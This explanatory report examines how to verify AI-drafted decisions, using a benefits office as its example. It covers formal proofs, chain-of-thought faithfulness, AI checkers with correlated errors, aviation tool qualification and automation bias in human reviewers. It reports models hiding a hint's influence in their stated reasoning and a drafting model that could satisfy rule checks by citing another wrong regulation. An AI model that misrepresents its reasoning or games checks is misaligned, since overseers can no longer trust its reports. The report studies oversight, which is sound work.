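The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked for a translation into Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, and Lean accepted it even though the written proof was wrong.

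Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much more important case. On 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. It released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with both a written proof and a Lean version. One step of the written proof bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In a different step, both the bound and the argument for it differ between the two versions.

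Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but mathematicians who read the paper to understand why it is true are reading an argument that Lean has not checked. A benefits office could have the same problem if it recalculated every award correctly but sent out the AI's original reasons.

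Comparing text with code is hard to automate. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve in every case. But that result covers all possible texts, and a person can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version.

Software can make it manageable for authors to check that a formal theorem means what their paper says. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that displays each assumption in a Lean theorem next to the passage it came from, and marks any assumption that the paper leaves unstated. An author can then confirm the meaning without reading the Lean proofs. For one paper, the Lean development containing those proofs ran to about 26,000 lines. The tool's developers also tried it on another of their own papers, where it proved 20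 of the 29 results and showed that two others were false and could not be repaired. Neither of those two was a main result.

Formal proof has a limited role in a benefits office. The office could prove that its calculator always ignores the first 300 of income when a caseworker ticks the box for carers. The proof would not show that the claimant is a carer, or that the programmer interpreted regulation 40 as a court would.

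### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Rochia found that most AI outputs don't show the process behind them. An explanation written by the AI seems to show it. Many models write out a series of steps leading to the answer, called a chain of thought, and a reviewer may be tempted to read those steps instead of opening the file.

A model's reasoning steps do not always show how it reached its answer. In one common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is correct. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. The reasoning would look orderly, and a reader could not tell from it that the hint had changed the answer.

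Other experiments alter the model's reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning steps or replace them with meaningless text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that reading a chain of thought cannot show whether the model relied on it, because the chain may contain everything needed to justify an answer that the model took directly from the question.

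*Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the steps to perform the task, as it might in a long calculation. The evidence on model size is mixed. The same paper reports signs of unfaithful reasoning especially in larger models, whereas *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes larger models as generally more faithful. An office therefore can't assume that a reassuring result for one system will hold for another.

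A faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately describes how the system reached its decision, can still be wrong. In the example, the system might faithfully explain that it refused the claim because an income of 1,850 was too high, even though the payslip shows 1,350. The explanation would also leave out regulation 40 if the rule had played no part in the decision.

Explanations are more useful as a source of claims to check. A reviewer can trace each stated reason, and the office can test whether it mattered. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factors that a model called decisive and see whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implied. The office could change the income from 1,850 to 1,350 and run the claim again. If the system still refused it, the income could not have been the whole reason, and the reviewer would know to look for others.

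### The methods compared

The costs below are rough estimates for an office like the one in the example.

| Method | Cost | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tracing | Minutes per draft, more if the sources are long | False citations, misread payslips, sources that don't support the conclusion | Omitted exceptions, arithmetic slips, errors in the source |
| Recalculation from the original data | Seconds, once someone has entered the figures | Arithmetic slips, misread payslips | False citations, exceptions missing from the formula |
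| Re-performance | Nearly as long as deciding the claim without AI | Misread payslips, arithmetic slips, exceptions the caseworker knows about | False citations, errors that the caseworker and the AI share |
| Working from a list of exceptions and the unused documents | Several minutes per draft, plus upkeep of the list | Omitted exceptions, overlooked documents | Facts missing from the file, exceptions missing from the list |
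| Known-answer tests | Days to prepare, little to repeat | Recurring errors in the types of claim tested | Errors in an individual draft, situations nobody included |
| Outcome comparison | Little staff time, but months of delay | Unexpected errors that later records or appeals reveal | Errors that nobody appeals or records |
| Formal proof | Specialist time to write the formal statement and confirm its meaning | Gaps and invalid steps in the formal argument | A formal statement that means something else, false facts, errors in the written version |
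| Reading the model's explanation | A minute or less | Visible contradictions | Plausible but false reasons, omitted exceptions |

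## Checking AI outputs with software and other AI models

Software can run several of these checks before a person opens the draft. The usual sequence runs from the cheapest check to the most expensive: fixed rules, then a second AI model that compares the draft with its sources, then a human reviewer for whatever remains.

### Rules, then a model, then a person

A fixed rule is ordinary program code that gives a yes-or-no answer. It can test whether a date has the right format, whether an amount falls within the legal range, or whether a cited regulation exists. In the refusal of the housing supplement, such rules would catch the invented regulation and the arithmetic error but miss the misread income, because the wrong figure is still a possible income.

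When a draft fails, the office takes a risk if it sends the draft back to the drafting model for another attempt. A model told that regulation 51 does not exist may instead cite regulation 31, which exists but concerns something else, and the new draft will pass. If the office repeats this until the draft satisfies every rule, any remaining errors will be ones the rules can't detect. The reviewer should therefore see which rules the first draft broke, even if the current draft breaks none.

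The second model gets the draft and the whole file, so it can compare the stated income with the payslip. If the office also supplies the list of exceptions, the model can search for evidence of each one. It is then more likely than a word search to connect a letter about dialysis appointments with the rule for carers. It should include the passage behind each flag so that the reviewer can confirm the problem without searching the file.

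If reviewers open only the drafts that the model flags, every error the model missed goes out. If they open all the drafts, an error goes out only when both the model and the reviewer miss it.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the checking model catches 70% of errors, the same share as the reviewers, and wrongly flags 5% of correct drafts. Each day it would flag 28 of the 40 drafts with errors and 48 of the 960 without. If a reviewer needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, those 48 would take four hours of staff time a day, which the office could probably manage. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of correct drafts, the 288 false alarms would take 24 hours of staff time a day. Only about one flag in 11 would be right, and reviewers would soon learn to dismiss flags without checking them.

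OpenAI faced this problem when it built an AI reviewer for computer code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of a flag roughly as follows:

value = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking the flag − P(incorrect) × harm from a false alarm

Suppose that in the benefits office, catching an error saves 60 minutes of later work on appeals, checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does additional harm equivalent to 10 minutes of work by delaying a payment. At a 5% false alarm rate, 37% of flags are correct and the average flag produces a net gain of about 11 minutes. At a 30% rate, the average flag produces a net loss of about 9 minutes.

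OpenAI chose to let its review model miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. An office can safely make the same choice if people still read every draft, but not if they open only flagged drafts, since nobody will find the errors the model misses. The formula also overstates the saving from flags when a human reviewer reads every draft, because that reviewer would have found some of the errors anyway.

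### The arithmetic of correlated errors

If the model and the reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The office's escaped errors fall from 12 a day to 3.6. Misses are usually related, however, because a smudged payslip or an obscure rule is hard for everyone. Statisticians measure the relationship with a correlation, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same errors. For two checkers that each miss 30%,

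joint miss rate = 0.09 + correlation × 0.21

where 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the variance of an event that happens 30% of the time.

| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Escaped errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 7.8 |
| 1 | 30% | 12 |

At a correlation of 0.5, reviewers miss 65% of the errors that the model missed, compared with 30% of all errors. This is because those the model misses are mostly the difficult ones.

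Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never influence each other. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and each checker misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each misses 30% overall. But together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, which averages 13%, instead of the 9% they would miss if their misses were uncorrelated.

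### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. The method depends on different teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Working separately from the same specification, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

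The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes came from the same faulty reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Using programs from different universities didn't prevent common faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities.

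A pair of programs was still far safer than either program alone. In the paper's million tests, an average program failed about 700 times, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. If the failures had been independent, a pair would be expected to fail together less than once. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the safety of a pair more than thirtyfold.

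Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, and they wrote that the result did not show that the method never works. The method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method was long confined mainly to safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first. People are trying it again now that language models write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

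### Evidence that AI models share mistakes

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with more options, two models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

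These percentages matter for a checker that answers the question itself and compares the results, since two different wrong answers still produce a disagreement that someone can investigate. They are not correlations, so they do not fit into the formula above. Suppose the checking model is wrong on half of the questions that the drafting model gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the checker approves 30% of the drafting model's errors. If they matched only at the chance rate, it would approve about 17%. Some of the agreement could also come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

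Using a checking model from a different supplier helps only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If an office replaces both of its models with better ones, each may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the two may share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

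In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had 9 models mark the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions as right or wrong, without giving the judges the correct answers. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model it marked, counting only agreement beyond what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a model from another family 67% correct, although the second was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

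The judges in that experiment were reviewing the answers rather than verifying them, because they could rely only on their own knowledge. A model that checks a drafting model's income figure against a payslip has evidence that doesn't depend on what either model learned in training. It should therefore share fewer of the drafting model's mistakes, though both could still misread the same smudged digit.

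A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the benchmark's questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the paper attributes the vote's shortfall to these shared errors. Weaker models in the pool may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

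However, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so in nearly all the cases where the majority was wrong, some model disagreed with it. If an institution had a person look up the law whenever any model disagreed, it would miss very few errors. It would also get a great many false alarms, because the weakest of the 15 models will often be the only one to disagree.

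### AI code review at OpenAI

OpenAI's code reviewer provides some of the better evidence that AI checking finds real errors. It examines proposed changes to a program before a developer merges them, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The researchers also report that fewer merged changes needed a bug fix later, but they give no figure.

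Much of the improvement came from giving the reviewing model more evidence. When it saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it read the rest of the program and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. Running the code is verification in the full sense, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on what the model predicted.

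The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding system, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues interpret these rates as showing similar effectiveness. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in the system's own. Shared blind spots would produce this gap, but the bugs in AI-written code may instead have been harder to find.

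These are a company's figures about its own product, and they mostly concern the comments the reviewer made. A developer may change code for style, or because complying is quicker than arguing. The test on confirmed bugs could include only bugs someone had already found, so it can't measure how many bugs both the reviewer and the developers missed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

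### Does AI checking create false confidence?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human time for verification is becoming the scarce resource as AI output gets cheaper, which makes it tempting to have AI verify AI. They write that this shortcut "manufactures false confidence, as correlated blind spots propagate".

The evidence supports the concern about correlated blind spots. Whether an institution becomes overconfident depends on how it treats the second check. Suppose the benefits office, which has 40 errors a day to catch, adds a checking model that misses 30% of them. Its managers assume that the model's misses are unrelated to the reviewers', so they cut the standard check from 8 minutes to 4.6, at which point reviewers working alone would miss half of all errors. The managers expect 40 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6 errors to escape each day.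 If the correlation between the model's misses and the reviewers' is 0.5, 10.6 escape.

That is slightly better than the 12 escaped errors it had before, and the office has saved more than 40% of its reviewing time. But the managers believe they have halved wrong decisions, and they won't be able to tell from their records of corrections that this is false. If this belief leads them to open only the flagged drafts, at least 12 errors a day will escape, plus any that reviewers wrongly dismiss as false alarms.

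Catalini and colleagues are therefore right that it is dangerous to count an AI check as independent, but adding an AI check to a human one can reduce errors even when the two are strongly correlated. Their warning applies most to a model that judges an answer from its own knowledge, and less to one that opens a document or runs a test. The correlation of 0.5 is also an assumption. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues compared models with other models, and a benefits reviewer may miss quite different errors from those a machine misses.

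### Aviation's rule for tools that nobody checks

Aviation engineers have a rule for deciding when software can take over a check. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and its companion, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to write and test it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts both as one way of meeting American safety rules, and European regulators recognise them too. Slides from SoS-VO, a security research network, quote the central rule: a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output (*Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*).

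Qualification means producing evidence that the tool can be trusted for one particular use. The amount of evidence depends on what the tool replaces and on how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be, rated from level A (the most dangerous) to level D. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains the levels of tool qualification, which run from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The last column gives rough equivalents in the benefits office.

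| Use of the tool | Software level A | Software level D | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the product | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | A system that drafts decisions nobody checks |
| Checks one thing, and its result justifies dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | A model whose clean result lets a draft skip the reviewer |
| Checks one thing and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | A program that looks up cited regulations |

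The middle row matters most for AI checking. Aviation relies on several successive checks, which Pothon calls filters, and a tool in this row removes one of them. An engineer who can't produce the evidence for TQL-4 may still use the tool at TQL-5, but must keep the other check. The benefits office could apply the same principle by using a checking model freely while reviewers read every draft, and requiring much stronger evidence before reviewers stop reading every draft.

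The rule also applies to drafts that the model doesn't flag. A reviewer who examines a flag is verifying the model's output, but when the model reports no problem and the draft goes straight out, nobody has verified that report, and any errors the model missed go out with the draft.

### Why language models are hard to qualify

At TQL-4, the tool's requirements must describe everything it does, and someone must verify that the tool meets them. This is easy for a program that looks up regulation numbers but much harder for a model told to find anything wrong with a draft, because nobody can list everything that might be wrong.

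*AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop on safety-critical software, gives other reasons. A language model's output is probabilistic, while qualification assumes a predictable tool. Users may not know how the supplier trained the model, and it may be impossible to estimate how many errors it will miss or how many false alarms it will raise.

Variable output is probably the lesser problem for a benefits office, which already relies on people whose answers also vary. The office can also estimate the model's miss rate by running it on drafts with known errors. With 300 such errors, a measured miss rate of 30% would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. Aircraft software must meet a far stricter standard. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability such software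 needs, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

Updates are a more practical difficulty. If a qualified tool or its working environment changes, the FAA expects an analysis of how the change affects the tool, and further verification may follow. A supplier may update a language model several times a year. Unless the office repeated its test with the 300 known errors after each update, the results would apply to a model it no longer used.

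Standards bodies are working on rules for AI tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from the same workshop, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying these tools. It also lists ED-324, an aviation standard for AI planned for the end of 2026.

Another approach is to qualify a small program that checks the complicated tool's output, rather than the tool itself. In a 2017 report for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues examined whether engineers could do this for tools that analyse software and produce a proof of their conclusions, which the small program would check. In a similar way, the benefits office could have its checking model copy out the line of the payslip that shows the income. An ordinary program would then confirm that the line appears in the document and that the amount matches the draft. The office would still have to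 check that the model had picked the right line from the right payslip, but it would no longer have to trust the model to compare the figures.

This works for errors that a short piece of evidence can expose. No single line can confirm a model's finding that nothing in the file suggests the claimant is a carer, so someone has to read the whole file.

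## What human reviewers catch and miss

The benefits office's formula assumes that the share of errors a reviewer catches depends only on time, so a reviewer who spends eight minutes on a file always finds 70% of them. In experiments with doctors, teachers and radiologists, that share also depended on how rare the errors were, what reviewers saw first, and who they thought had produced the work.

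### Physicians and AI-drafted messages

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a draft to edit before "sending". Four drafts contained a serious error. One had a typo in a drug's name. Another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

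PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each of these four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An institution that took edits as a sign of careful review would have wrongly concluded that these four had reviewed the draft carefully.

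The study was small. Because every physician worked from AI drafts, it can't show how many of the same symptoms they would have overlooked when writing a reply themselves. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, compared with 4% in the benefits office, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

### Ability and threshold

A detection rate reflects both the reviewer's ability to tell good drafts from bad and the reviewer's threshold, meaning how suspicious they have to be before querying a draft. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two.

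Every draft leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Drafts with errors arouse more of it on average, but some correct drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Ability is the distance between the average suspicion that each kind of draft arouses, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists call it d′ ("d prime") and calculate it from two percentages:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

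Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose the office's reviewers, who catch 70% of errors, also wrongly query 5% of correct drafts. Their d′ is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17. If they keep that ability but change their threshold, the results change a great deal:

| Reviewers | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Escaped errors a day |
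|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, querying 15% of correct drafts | 87% | 144 | 5.1 |
| Same ability, querying 5% | 70% | 48 | 12 |
| Same ability, querying 1% | 44% | 10 | 22.5 |
| Higher ability (d′ of 3), querying 5% | 91% | 48 | 3.5 |

Telling reviewers to be more careful may only lower their threshold for flagging a draft, which catches more errors but delays more correct payments. Showing them the payslip beside the draft improves their ability to tell errors from correct drafts, so they can catch more errors without raising more false alarms. The published figures from Biro's study cover only the errors that physicians missed, so readers can't tell whether the physicians failed to see the problems or wanted stronger evidence before changing a draft.

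### Rare errors

People are much worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later work found the same tendency in trained people, including radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

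Much of this may be a change of threshold, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse it that way in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Such a shift can be reasonable from the reviewer's point of view. In the benefits office, correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. A reviewer who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, and who considered a false alarm as bad as a missed error, would query a draft only on evidence at least 24 times as likely to appear in a wrong draft as in a correct one.

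With a d′ of 2.17, reviewers following that rule would catch only about 14 of the day's 40 errors and raise about five false alarms. They would make about 31 mistakes a day, compared with 60 under the office's current threshold (12 missed errors and 48 false alarms), but the number of wrong decisions reaching claimants would rise from 12 to about 26.

This problem gets worse as the AI improves. If the drafting system's error rate fell to 1%, the 20 reviewers, following the same rule, would together catch one or two errors a day. The office would send out fewer wrong decisions because the drafts would be better, but the check would contribute very little. To keep it useful, the office would have to persuade reviewers that missing an error is far worse than raising an unnecessary query, and avoid penalising them for queries that turn out to be wrong.

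Mind wandering is a rival explanation. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to it, based on an experiment that recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for a target that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The two explanations make different predictions. A higher threshold should reduce both false alarms and detections, whereas someone who has stopped paying attention loses the ability to tell good from bad.

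Results from attempted remedies fit the threshold explanation somewhat better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues made to the task, such as forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that helped was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. After these bursts, people detected more targets but also raised more false alarms, as would be expected if they had only become more willing to report a target.

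*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study of another remedy, calls the effect "particularly stubborn". Its probe trials resemble planted errors, which are known mistakes that an institution can hide among its real cases.

Responding more slowly did not help the volunteers detect more, which casts doubt on the benefits office's formula, in which every extra minute increases detections. However, the volunteers were looking for objects in pictures. A caseworker comparing an income figure with a payslip follows a series of steps and can complete more of them with more time. The laboratory results apply most directly to a reviewer who skims each draft to see whether anything looks wrong.

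### Attention over a long session

Psychologists have also studied vigilance, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals. On a long watch, such as an hour at a radar screen, people tend to detect fewer signals as time passes. Biro and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to the physicians in their study, because most of the drafts they read were sound. But reading 18 messages is a short task, so trust in the drafts may explain more of the result than fatigue does.

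The vigilance experiments also differ from document review in how long the material stays visible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the experiments used signals that soon disappeared, while a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A benefits reviewer whose mind wanders can likewise reread the paragraph. That helps only if the reviewer notices the lapse, and a heavy workload discourages rereading even then.

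### What wrong advice does to experts

Skitka and colleagues proposed that automation bias may arise because an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or to work through what they have. *Black Box Warning* applies this explanation to medical AI.

In the benefits office, one reviewer might never open the payslip because the draft already states an income. That reviewer cannot detect an error in the figure, and putting the payslip on the screen would help. Another might open the payslip, see 1,350 instead of the draft's 1,850, and assume there was a reason for the difference. This reviewer has too high a threshold for acting on the error and needs to know that overruling the system is acceptable.

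*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that measured how wrong advice affects doctors. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

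The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases. If the whole unadjusted difference came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those three were about 23 points lower.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the other group. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did measure accuracy without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

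Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in radiologists. They told 27 of them that a new AI product had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms. There was no such product, and the researchers chose the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

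| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. In a 2026 breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees got 84.0% of cases right when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Early-stage trainees accounted for most of that drop, while the accuracy of advanced trainees stayed fairly stable.

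### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, regardless of its source. It can look like automation bias, because a reviewer who accepts an AI's figure might have accepted the same figure from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two by changing only the label on a suggested grade.

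In one study, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one student exercise, a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw an exercise with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. Half of the teachers believed that a colleague had suggested the grade, and half believed that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought was right.

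| Suggested grade | Original error | Average error left, "colleague" | Average error left, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 3 points | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 3 points | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error that teachers left in harsh grades by 0.3 points, or 22%. It had no statistically significant effect on the lenient grades. Teachers were therefore more willing to let an unduly harsh grade stand when they believed an AI had given it.

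The suggestion itself mattered more than its label. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague still left almost half of the harsh error in place, although they had a list showing which answers were right. Anchoring probably accounts for much of this, but no group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may come from teachers' own ideas about marking.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers deferred to a harsh AI mainly because they thought it competent. This explanation is less secure than the main result. The teachers rated the source's ability only after they had entered their grades, so they may have adjusted their opinion to fit those grades. The paper also reports that teachers thought AI less able than a colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI label made a harsh grader seem more competent.

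Younger, more highly educated and more technically confident teachers deferred most clearly to the harsh AI grade. Some differences between groups were too uncertain to rely on, but the pattern does not suggest that an office can solve the problem by choosing reviewers who are comfortable with technology.

A grade is a single number, but a generative model also surrounds its answer with confident prose. Many people suspect that fluent writing makes a wrong answer more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

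### Good advice ignored, and advice that suits the reviewer

People also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial of 50 physicians, found that those with access to a language model did not score significantly higher than those with only their usual resources. The median scores were 76% and 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

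The physicians evidently left much of the model's knowledge unused. Some may have seen good answers and rejected them, but others may not have known what to ask. In a benefits office, where reviewers already have the draft decision on the screen, the equivalent failure is overruling a correct one.

Reviewers may also accept advice selectively. Goulas and colleagues warn that a recommendation can appeal to teachers because it confirms their first impression of a student, which would reinforce any prejudice behind it. Their experiment didn't test this, since it varied the grade and its source but not the student's background. A caseworker who believed that young single men exaggerate their difficulties might likewise accept a doubtful refusal for one of them but question the same refusal for a pensioner. An overall detection rate of 70% could then conceal rates of 80% for one group and 60%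 for another. The office would see the difference only if it measured each group separately.

Review removes errors, even in the studies that show its weaknesses. The Greek teachers reduced a three-point mistake by a third to a half. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which implies that they overruled it in the rest. They could look at the heart tracing themselves, as a caseworker can with a payslip.

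### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the first answer people see anchors their judgment, reviewers should do better by forming their own view first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* with 70 American physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, while the other gave theirs first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

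Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, those who judged first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two AI groups was too small to be statistically reliable, in a trial designed to detect gaps of about ten points. But physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most.

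Judging cases before seeing the AI's advice had no advantage in this trial. But the AI was usually right, scoring 87% on its own, and being pulled towards a good answer raises a physician's score. The trial didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so it can't show which order helps physicians catch them better. Among the physicians who judged first, revising after seeing the AI's advice improved the decisions that mattered most in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

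The order of work also affected the AI. Physicians who judged first gave the system their own answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be separate, contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A benefits office that asked reviewers to enter the income before opening the draft would need to make sure the drafting system had already finished and couldn't see their entry.

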